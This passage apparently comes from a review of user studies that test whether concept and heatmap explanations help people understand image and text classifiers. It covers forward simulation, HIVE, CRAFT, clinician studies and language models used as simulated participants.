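| Odd one out | Several examples of a feature and one intruder | Pick the intruder | 17% with six items, 20% with five |
| Forced choice | Images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, and two new images | Pick the new image that activates the unit more | 50% |
| Pointing | Examples with heatmaps, and one new image | Click where the feature is active | Depends on the scale |
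| Describing | Examples with heatmaps | Say in words what the feature represents | Depends on the scale |

The odd-one-out task only requires people to see that some examples belong together. Forced choice and pointing require them to apply what they noticed to a new image, and describing also requires them to put it into words. The tasks suit images and text because people can see what an example shows. With gyroscope traces, a participant might miss the intruder because the traces are hard to read, even if the feature stands for something as familiar as pouring.

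### Odd one out

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* used this task to test ACE, which groups image segments by their activations. Thirty people looked at sets of six images and picked the one that was conceptually different. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% of the time for groups people had labelled by hand. In a second experiment, participants saw four segments from one ACE group beside four random segments from the same class, and 95.6% of the time they chose the ACE group as more meaningful. They also described their choice in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the answers.

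ACE's groups are clearly coherent, but people agreed less about what to call them. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These two readings lead to different expectations about a picture of a hand, and the odd-one-out task cannot show which reading is true of the network.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, argue that a feature is interpretable if a person can intuitively tell which examples activate it, even if the feature has no name. They tested themselves on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from a small language model. Each question showed four short passages that activated a feature and one that did not, and they had to pick out the one that did not. They were right 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the activating passages came from the feature's strongest activations. Accuracy exceeded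 80% for a third of the 56 features and was below 30% for one in seven.

Some of this success may come from how the examples were presented. The program highlighted the words that activated the feature, but in the intruder it highlighted random words. Some features are active on several neighbouring words, so scattered highlights could sometimes reveal the intruder.

### Choosing between two new images

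*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the forced-choice task for the hidden layers of GoogLeNet, an image network. One side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated a feature map, and the other showed nine that activated it least. Two new photographs, one from each extreme, appeared in the middle, and participants picked the one they thought activated the map strongly.

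The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images. A program makes a synthetic image by starting from random noise and changing the pixels to raise the activation, which is supposed to isolate what the network responds to. In an experiment with ten people, accuracy was 92% with photographs, 82% with synthetic images and close to 50% without any reference images. In a second experiment, with 23 people, it was 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% with photographs and 64% with synthetic images. Experts did no better than lay people.

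These scores are close to an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues deliberately chose the most extreme photographs. They were also often surprised that participants found the right image, and did not know how the participants had done it. Three participants said that the least activating images had been important to their decisions.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the task to compare nine networks. They picked 84 random units from each and analysed 76,000 answers from people recruited online. When the references were photographs, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Larger networks and larger training sets brought no improvement over GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old.

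For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested a slightly harder version of the task, which kept the same reference images but took the new photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, with a matching change at the bottom. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, so participants had mostly learned what the most extreme images look like. Descriptions based on a unit's 15 strongest inputs are also limited to these extremes.

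The harder photographs might activate the unit for a different reason, which the reference images couldn't have revealed. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the activations taper off smoothly, without a second peak. However, a unit that responds strongly to lids and weakly to keys could also produce a smooth curve if the two ranges overlap. But if the harder photographs do activate the unit for a different reason, the reference images are a poor explanation of the unit anyway.

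### Right answers without understanding

A score above 50% is impressive only if people can't reach it by other means. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, covered a photograph with a square patch in one of two places and asked which version would activate a unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to a dog's eye, not its whole face, should be able to tell. Accuracy was 68% with synthetic reference images and 66% to 67% with the other kinds. But people who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. They may have assumed that the unit responds to the main object and picked the version that left more of it visible. So although accuracy with synthetic images was 18 percentage points above chance, the images added only about 8 points.

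Colin and colleagues identified a different shortcut in the forced-choice task. If the least activating images all show corn, and so does one of the new photographs, a participant can choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to. To measure the effect, they repeated the task for two networks from the 2023 comparison, but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking (number 25,000 of 50,000). Participants could learn almost nothing about the unit from those images, so they should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

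In the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. These scores are 23 and 26 points above the new baselines, and Colin and colleagues conclude that ViT-B/32 is really the more interpretable of the two. That conclusion depends on subtracting the baseline, which is not the only reasonable correction. Suppose that elimination settles a share $g$ of the trials, understanding settles a share $u$ of the others, and people guess the rest. Their accuracy is then

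$$1-\tfrac12(1-g)(1-u)$$

In the control experiment $u$ is 0, so $g$ is 0.20 for ResNet-50 and 0.072 for ViT-B/32. With these values, the original scores give $u$ = 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. The control shows that raw forced-choice scores cannot rank networks that are a few points apart.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

In their own study, Colin and colleagues dropped the second photograph, so participants could not answer by elimination. They compared six vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process them together. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text.

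Because single units are often polysemantic, the researchers tested SAE features from the last layer of each network. For each of 559 photographs, they picked the three features that contributed most to the network's classification, which gave 545 to 1,305 different features per network. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs and nine heatmaps showing where the feature was active. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

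In the pointing task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. A heatmap method called RISE, which hides random parts of the photograph and records the effect, supplied the right answer. Let $p$ be the percentile of the clicked pixel's heatmap value, as a fraction, and $p_\mu$ the percentile of the average value. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

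A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on a pixel of the highest value scores 1. If a feature is active in only a small area, the average might lie at the 80th percentile. A click at the 90th percentile, halfway from there to the 100th, would score 0.75.

Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks would score $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$ on average, which is 0.35 in this example. The error works against features confined to a small area, so it can't explain why networks with such features scored higher. A bigger worry is that people don't click at random. Someone who always clicked on the main object might score quite well, and the scale doesn't correct for that.

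In the describing task, participants wrote one sentence about the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the sentences for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the average CLIP similarity between the description and small crops around the most active point in each of the nine photographs. Descriptions of other features have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity in meaning between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

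| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointing (0 to 100) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which is about the same size as the four foundation models, did better than all of them at pointing, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility are larger than they look because the scale is narrow. ViT-B scored 0.083 above the baseline and SigLIP 0.063. ViT-B may have done better because training on labelled photographs favours features for things that already have names, at least in the last layer, the only one tested.

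The evidence for ViT-B's lead is also stronger than the evidence for a general claim about supervised training. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, every network's score fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B still came first, but ViT-S fell behind DINOv3 and CLIP. The instability of SAE features seems to matter less. Depending on the network, 50% to 84% of features reappeared in a second SAE with a different random start, and both supervised networks still led when only those features were counted.

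### Which networks have readable features?

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between networks' interpretability scores and their accuracy at classifying images, dividing them into regions, or telling which patches belong to the same object. They conclude that capability and interpretability are independent, but six networks are too few to show this. All six correlations with classification and region accuracy were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so they could have missed a real trade-off.

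Locality was the best predictor. It measures how far a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image:

$$H=\frac{\sqrt n-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt n-1}$$

Here $x$ is the list of heatmap values and $n$ is the number of pixels. $H$ is 0 if every pixel has the same value and 1 if a single pixel has all the activity. Across the six networks, average locality correlated with pointing (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). This is probably because people can focus on a small active region, whereas with a diffuse one they have to guess what large parts of several photographs have in common. DINOv3, whose training explicitly promotes local features, did much better at pointing than DINOv2.

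Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for similar relationships in 2023 and found none. Units with a sharply localised peak were not reliably easier to interpret, and neither were rarely active units. This is compatible with the result of Colin and colleagues, who compared whole networks rather than single units. But their method may have produced part of that result, because they calculated locality from RISE heatmaps, showed RISE heatmaps to the participants and scored the clicks against them.

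Agreement with human judgments of similarity also predicted readable features, but only when the judgments were about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one set of these judgments, the correlations with the three scores were 0.84 to 0.85. On a second set, they were 0.60 to 0.71 and not significant. Agreement on fine differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, had no clear relationship with any score.

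This gives some support for training networks on human similarity judgments, provided the judgments are about broad categories. The support is limited because it comes from the same six networks, and because testing nine possible predictors against three scores could produce a few strong correlations by chance. A direct test would be to train a network on such judgments and repeat the pointing and describing tasks.

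### Confident but wrong

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 scored lowest on pointing and agreement and second-lowest on plausibility. Across the six networks, confidence correlated at only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. A user study based on whether people say they understand a feature could therefore rank one of the least readable networks first.

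People's confidence sometimes matches their accuracy. Borowski and colleagues found that people were both more accurate and more confident with photographs than with synthetic images. But participants in that experiment learned after every answer whether they had been right. People who read an explanation of a classifier's decision seldom get such feedback.

Plausibility scores are also limited, because a high score means only that, according to CLIP, the description fits what is visible around the feature's strongest activations. The score can still reveal when someone has described the wrong part of the picture. For one feature, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29 and "stingray" 0.26 on crops around those activations, while both scored the same on whole photographs.

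The score uses no images in which the feature is inactive, so it does not penalise descriptions that are too broad, such as "vehicles" for a bus feature. It also cannot separate properties that always occur together in the crops. A correct description may get a low score if CLIP has not learned the pattern it describes. Agreement between people does not solve these problems, because people who see the same nine photographs can all make the same mistake.

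Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their score is only a proxy, and they checked it with six other image-text models. The two supervised networks came first and second with all six models, and SigLIP came last. CLIP's rank was less stable, as it led the foundation models when the scores came from CLIP itself but was fifth of the six networks when they came from a model called BLIP.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes sanity checks for scores that rate descriptions of units. It cautions that a score that fails should not be relied on, but that passing every check does not show a score is good. The paper also compares scores on units whose correct description is known, mostly in the final layer. The results may not carry over to hidden layers, where the correct descriptions are unknown.

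### From a feature to a decision

Someone can name a feature correctly and still be unable to say when it will be active. Most participants in the study by Chiaburu and colleagues recognised "branches" and "water" but found it much harder to predict the activations. In 6 of the 20 test images, the feature was inactive everywhere, and only 7 of the 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of these cases. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

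To predict the classifier's decision, a participant must also know how it weights the features. Suppose the coffee classifier has three features, which stand for twisting a lid, pouring and dipping a tea bag, and a participant recognises all three perfectly. The classifier adds 3 points for twisting and 1 for pouring, subtracts 5 for the tea bag, and labels the recording "making coffee" if the total is above zero. A recording in which the wearer twists the lid off a jar of sugar, pours water and dips a tea bag gets −1. If the classifier subtracted only 3 points for the tea bag, the total would be 1 and the label would be wrong. The participant would get a perfect score on all four tasks with either classifier, because none of the tasks involves the weights or the label.

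In the experiments on ACE, too, people judged whether the groups were coherent and meaningful, while a computer separately tested whether they mattered to the network. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. People could recognise the concepts, but no participant had to use them to predict the network's answer. The same is true of the ConEx study, in which people matched pictures of concepts.

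Paulo and Belrose also argue that scores based on predicting activations are correlational and may miss how a feature affects the output. To find out whether people understand a model's decision, researchers have to ask them to predict it, as in forward simulation.

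## Do explanations help people predict what a classifier will decide?

In a forward simulation study, participants first practice by looking at some inputs with the classifier's decisions and explanations of those decisions. They then predict the classifier's decisions on new inputs. A prediction is right if it matches the classifier's decision, even when that decision is wrong. For example, *VisionLogic* (2025), a paper on visual concepts, instructs participants in its study to focus on how the AI behaves, not on what they think is correct.

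The test has to hide the classifier's decision, because participants could otherwise copy it. An explanation can also give the decision away. If a tool highlights sensor recordings in brown for "making coffee" and in green for "making tea", anyone who notices this would get a perfect score without knowing anything about lids or kettles. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, therefore also hid the explanations during the test, so participants could use only what they had learned during practice.

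People can learn a lot from inputs and decisions alone, so the study also needs a group that practises on the same examples without explanations. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's decision on a new input, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ the prediction of someone who practised on $K$ examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ the prediction of someone who practised on them without. The utility of the explanations is

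$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\big)}$$

A utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The highest possible score depends on the task. If people are right 75% of the time without explanations, even perfect predictions give a utility of only 1.33.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their quality checks. Each person did one of three tasks, in three rounds of five practice images and seven test images. In the first task, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It misclassified about half of the images shown, so participants who only recognised the animal would predict its answers no better than chance. The second classifier distinguished leaves from two plant families that lay people can't tell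 apart by shape. The third was a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes and also misclassified about half of the images shown.

The study compared six heatmap methods. One control group saw no explanations, and another saw maps, unrelated to the classifier, of what stands out in a photograph. On huskies and wolves, people who practised with Grad-CAM correctly predicted the classifier's answers 82% of the time, compared with 62% for those without explanations. The best methods raised people's accuracy from 75% to about 85% on the leaves, but no method helped on the foxes.

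The unrelated maps lowered accuracy on the huskies and foxes, and the paper suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The results for the leaves don't fit that claim, since people who saw the unrelated maps did slightly better than people who saw no explanation.

Differences in faithfulness didn't explain the results. The researchers measured faithfulness by removing the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest and recording how far the class score fell. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores were the least useful to people. The researchers favor the explanation that a heatmap shows which part of the image the classifier used but not what it responded to there. Highlighting snow is enough because snow and grass look different, but a highlight on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the ear's width or its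 point. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

### Do concepts do better than heatmaps?

If heatmaps fail on the foxes because they leave out the "what", concepts should help. Fel and colleagues ran the same three tasks with concepts from two methods. Their own method, CRAFT, splits activations into parts, while ACE clusters image segments. One group saw only the CRAFT concepts for each class, as sets of example crops. Another also saw where each concept occurred in each practice image. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the classifier's decision, averaged over the three rounds.

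| What people practised with | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Maps unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| ACE concepts | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT concepts | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT concepts and their locations | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

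This is the most direct comparison of concepts and heatmaps that I know of. On huskies and wolves, concepts alone beat Grad-CAM by only about 2 percentage points, while concepts shown with their locations, which combine the two kinds of explanation, beat it by 12. On the leaves, this combination was about 1 point better than the best heatmaps. The heatmap figures come from the earlier study, so the groups were not recruited together, and small gaps in the results could easily reflect differences between the participants.

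On the fox images, people who used CRAFT did worse than people with no explanation, even though CRAFT shows what is in each region. This counts against the idea that people only lack that information. Perhaps the crops for the two kinds of fox looked as similar as the heatmaps did. The classifier's mistakes may also follow no rule that anyone could learn from 15 examples, in which case no explanation of this kind would help.

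### Accepting explanations of wrong decisions

A person who understands a classifier should be harder to convince when it is wrong. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this with 950 participants in 19 small studies. They compared four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the new image with prototypes, which are patches of training images. All except Grad-CAM are classifiers with built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches, ProtoPNet adds up similarities to prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

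In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with an explanation of the classifier's decision and judged whether the decision was right. The display left out the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanation.

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right decisions accepted | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |

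People accepted 55.2% of the wrong decisions for Grad-CAM and 64.4% for BagNet on photographs of everyday objects. Across all six studies, they accepted about 60%.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but we can't tell whether the explanations caused it, because no group judged decisions without them. Participants may have assumed that a classifier is usually right, or just tended to answer yes. The table does show that the explanations did little to help people tell right decisions from wrong ones. For Grad-CAM, the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect decisions were only 5 points apart.

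In another task, which was closer to forward simulation, participants saw four heatmaps for the same photograph, one for each of four unnamed classes, and chose the class they thought the classifier had predicted. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the classifier was right about the bird, people identified its prediction 69.2% of the time with Grad-CAM and 50.4% with BagNet. When it was wrong, they identified its prediction 53.6% of the time with Grad-CAM and 30.0% with BagNet.

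The BagNet result is surprising because participants could have worked out the prediction from the heatmaps alone. BagNet predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so they only had to find the heatmap with the most red and the least blue. The heatmaps for the leading classes apparently looked too similar for participants to do this. Showing people the full basis of a decision is therefore not enough for them to predict it if they can't see the difference that determined it.

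Prototype methods explain a decision by pointing out that part of the new image resembles a training image. This works only if people see the resemblance too. For ProtoTree, people's similarity ratings barely correlated with the classifier's (0.06).

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE is unfair to prototype methods. Participants in HIVE give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which vary a lot between people. HIVE also hides the activation values and sorts the prototypes by class, although many of these classifiers don't work that way. These are fair criticisms of the similarity ratings and the comparison between methods. But Kim and colleagues simplified the displays because pilot participants found the originals overwhelming. ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, and participants dealt with only the last two steps of each decision. The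 complete explanation would have been more accurate but probably harder to use.

### How many concepts can people keep track of?

Ramaswamy and colleagues adapted HIVE to measure how the number of concepts in an explanation affects people. They explained a scene classifier by giving each concept a positive or negative weight for each class, so that a bed, for example, counted towards "bedroom". Three groups of participants saw a picture and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked the ones present. The interface used their marks to update the scores of four classes, and the participants then chose the class they thought the classifier had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts. The study had 125 participants.

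| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Classifier's decision predicted | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

Longer lists took more time and led people to miss more of what was in the picture. The advantage over example images was about 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. With about 30 people in each group and individual scores that varied widely, a 7-point difference would not be unusual.

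The accuracy figures for concepts also measure how well participants recognised what was in the pictures, which is narrower than understanding the explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated them by taking the class that scored highest given the concepts participants had marked. A participant could score 100% by recognising every object, without reading the weights or knowing why a sofa counts against "bedroom". The researchers used only pictures for which the true concept labels led to the classifier's actual decision, so perfect recognition would have given 100%. The entire shortfall of about 36 points therefore came from participants and the dataset disagreeing about what was in the pictures.

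Participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study struggled with 32 everyday objects, which is a serious problem for explanations with many concepts, since a concept bottleneck model for birds may use 112 attributes. They recommend at most 32 concepts, but their results suggest a lower limit. Going from 8 to 32 concepts did not improve participants' predictions and nearly tripled the time they took.

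The number of concepts an explanation needs depends partly on how fine they are. An explanation of the coffee classifier could mention "kitchen work", "pouring water", or "tipping the hand by 60 degrees for four seconds". The first also covers making tea, and a complete explanation using concepts as fine as the last would need a very long list. Mishra and Rzeszotarski (2021), in *Crowdsourcing and Evaluating Concept-driven Explanations of Machine Learning Models*, collected concepts from online workers and tested explanations at different levels of detail. People estimated the model's predictions better when the explanations balanced coarse and fine concepts. The right balance probably depends on how similar the classes are.

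### Highlighting an unfamiliar signal

In image studies, people may predict well because they recognise the picture, not because the explanation helped. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by using meaningless signals. They generated curves of 200 readings that wandered at random, then added a peak to the curves in class A and a dip to those in class B, each spanning 30 readings at a random position. The random part had peaks and dips of similar size, so the added one was hard to find without help.

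The researchers told participants that an AI had assigned each curve to a class, and highlighted the part of the curve it had supposedly used. No trained classifier was involved. Because the researchers knew the true rule, they could control exactly how correct the highlighting was by sliding it sideways until it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right part. Each of the 200 participants saw only one of these levels. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

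The highlighting stayed on the screen during the test. Its position was unrelated to the class, so people had to look at the curve underneath it. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Correctness of the highlighting | Mean accuracy | Named the right pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 2 of 48 |

Most people could not say what the AI responded to, even when the highlighting was fully correct. The mean of 0.690 is also misleading, because few participants scored near it. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, while many others did no better than guessing. When the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 75% of the curves correctly.

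Baer and colleagues suggest that explanations stop working below a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% correctness. The data fit a simpler account equally well, in which accuracy declined fairly steadily, by 0.066 in the first step and 0.081 in the second, and then stopped falling because it had almost reached 0.5. The first drop was also too uncertain to confirm. Because every group saw some highlighting, the study can't show whether poorly placed highlighting misled people or merely failed to help them.

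Of the 23 people who saw fully correct highlighting and predicted well, 12 named the peaks and dips when describing the rule, 9 named something else, such as a trend, and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the 11 who didn't name the peaks and dips may have understood the rule but found it hard to put into words. Others may have learned to match shapes under the highlighting to a class without understanding the rule. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured regions and not the curve, so they may have missed what the colours were for.

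This study tested highlighting rather than concepts. It is the closest thing to a test of the answer "gyroscope z-axis, seconds 12 to 16", and it suggests that such an answer is of little use to most lay people even when it is true. "The signal peaks here" might work better, but this study doesn't show that. Testing it would take a different design, because the word "peak" gives away the class. Researchers would have to remove the explanations before the test, as Colin, Fel and colleagues did.

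### Concepts as a check on the classifier's advice

Some studies test whether explanations help people make their own decisions with a classifier's advice. This differs from testing whether people can predict the classifier, since a person can use advice well without being able to predict it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies of this kind with 705 participants in total. Participants judged whether emails were fraudulent in one study and tried to tell two species of sparrow apart in the other. They received advice from a concept bottleneck model with six concepts, and the researchers chose the examples so that the advice was right 80% of the time.

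| Share of correct judgments | Emails | Sparrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class only | 81% | 79% |
| Class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Class and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from the advice itself. Adding concepts raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

When the model misjudged an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, versus 55% for those who saw only the predicted class. Someone who reads that the model detected "time pressure" can check the email for it, whereas HIVE's participants couldn't check a heatmap this way. With the sparrows, however, seeing the concepts didn't significantly improve people's accuracy when the model was wrong, even though Bogani and colleagues had selected photographs in which every concept was clearly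 visible.

People who could change the concepts mostly used the option sensibly. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. But about a third of the people in each study never changed anything. Excluding them raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, which was significantly better than the 79% with the class alone. The people who remained may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding the inactive participants made no difference in the email study, which makes motivation a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

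### Do clinicians benefit?

Clinicians know what the concepts mean, so concepts might help them more than they help online workers. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared heatmaps, explanations in words, and both together, with 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays with an AI's help. Explanations in words led them to rely on the AI too much. Adding heatmaps reduced the problem, perhaps because a doctor who reads about a finding in the left lung can check whether the heatmap highlights that lung. The value of each kind of explanation also depended heavily on how factually correct it was, so a better text generator might change the result.

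Other clinical studies measured acceptance or trust. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who prescribe blood products before operations accepted a decision-support system's advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP scores or no explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists trusted a system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it gave reasons in words and marked the relevant regions. Neither result shows that the doctors understood the systems, and greater acceptance is an improvement only if it is limited to good advice.

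Explanations may also affect experts and lay people differently. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes an experiment on skin diseases that compared heatmaps, similar images and explanations written by a language model. Their effects differed between clinicians and lay people. Most of the studies in this section recruited online workers, whose results may therefore be a poor guide to how a doctor would use the same explanation.

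There is less evidence on experts who use concepts. According to Bogani and colleagues, Furby and colleagues let people with dermatology expertise correct a model's concepts in a realistic task. But every participant had both the concepts and the option to change them, so nobody can tell which helped, if either did.

### Preference and understanding

People like explanations enough to say they would accept a less accurate classifier to get them. HIVE's participants said they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it was more accurate, by 6.2% on average for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones. The explanations had mostly failed to help these same participants catch mistakes, which makes their willingness to give up accuracy hard to justify.

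Participants also overestimated how well they understood the methods. On average, they rated their understanding 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their scores. Several wrote that they had done worse than expected, and none wrote that they had done better.

Baer and colleagues found a similar mismatch. When the highlighting was 55% correct, participants did barely better than chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When it was fully correct, 59% agreed. In that group, people's ratings correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy (0.28 to 0.43), while in the other groups most of the correlations were close to zero. So people's sense of understanding was most misleading when the explanations were faulty.

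Preference still matters for design, because people don't benefit from explanations they won't read. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64. Most of the user studies of sensor systems measured preference too, but preference doesn't show that people can predict the classifier's decisions.

Most papers on explanation don't include a study with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers, included a human study. A keyword search will miss some studies, and not every paper claims that its explanations help people. But even if the search had missed nine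 out of ten human studies, the share would be about 7%.

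## Can language models stand in for people in these tests?

Forward simulation with people is slow and expensive, which may be one reason so few papers on explanation include a human study. Some researchers have therefore begun to use language models as participants. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used seven language models in place of people to repeat a user study of two kinds of explanation. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, though some matched people better than others.

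In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to concept explanations of text classifiers. They ran more than 23,000 tests with the language model GPT-4o-mini as the participant, for about $7.

### How ConSim works

The simulator is the language model that replaces the participant. It first receives a description of the task, the class names and a list of the classifier's concepts. Each concept appears as the five words that activate it most, with plus and minus signs to show how strongly it counts for or against each class. The simulator then receives 20 texts with the classifier's decisions. In some versions, its input also includes which concepts mattered for each text. Finally, it predicts the classifier's decisions on 20 new texts without explanations, and its score is the share it predicts correctly. The classifier had mislabelled half of all the texts, so a simulator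 that gave every text its correct label would score about 50%.

One of the classifiers predicted people's occupations from short biographies. A concept with words such as "dental" and "teeth" counted towards a prediction of "dentist", and so did a concept with the words "Patel", "Bangalore" and "Delhi". The second concept is more informative because the class name gives no reason to expect the classifier to link Indian names and places with dentists.

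ConSim compared five ways of extracting concepts with two baselines:

| Rank | Method | What counts as a concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Non-negative matrix factorisation | A part that can only add to the others, as in CRAFT |
| 2 (tie) | Sparse autoencoder | One of a long list of features, few of them active at once |
| 2 (tie) | Independent component analysis | A direction that varies independently of the others |
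| 4 | No extraction | A single unit |
| 5 | No explanation | – |
| 6 | Principal component analysis | A direction that captures as much variation as possible |
| 7 | Singular value decomposition | Much the same, without first subtracting the average |

The simulator performed worse with explanations from the last two methods than with no explanation. Matrix factorisation also ranked first with two other simulators, though it could run only on classifiers modified to have no negative activations. The ranks are based on how many other methods each method beat in at least half of the matched tests, so they don't show how large the differences were.

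The explanations made a clear difference only when the researchers hid the class names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". Poché and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

### Simulators that classify the texts themselves

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with different classifiers and newer simulators and found broadly the same ranking. They also tested word-importance scores and written reasons. With real class names, none of these explanations changed the scores much. Concepts from a sparse autoencoder, the best method in the replication, generally added one to three percentage points for three of the four simulators. For the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, every type of explanation lowered the average score.

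Given only the task and the class names, with no information about the classifier, the simulators often did well, scoring above 0.7 on several datasets. A simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5, so one that scored 0.7 must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The two models may make the same mistake because an ambiguous biography misleads both, or the dataset's label may be wrong and both models right.

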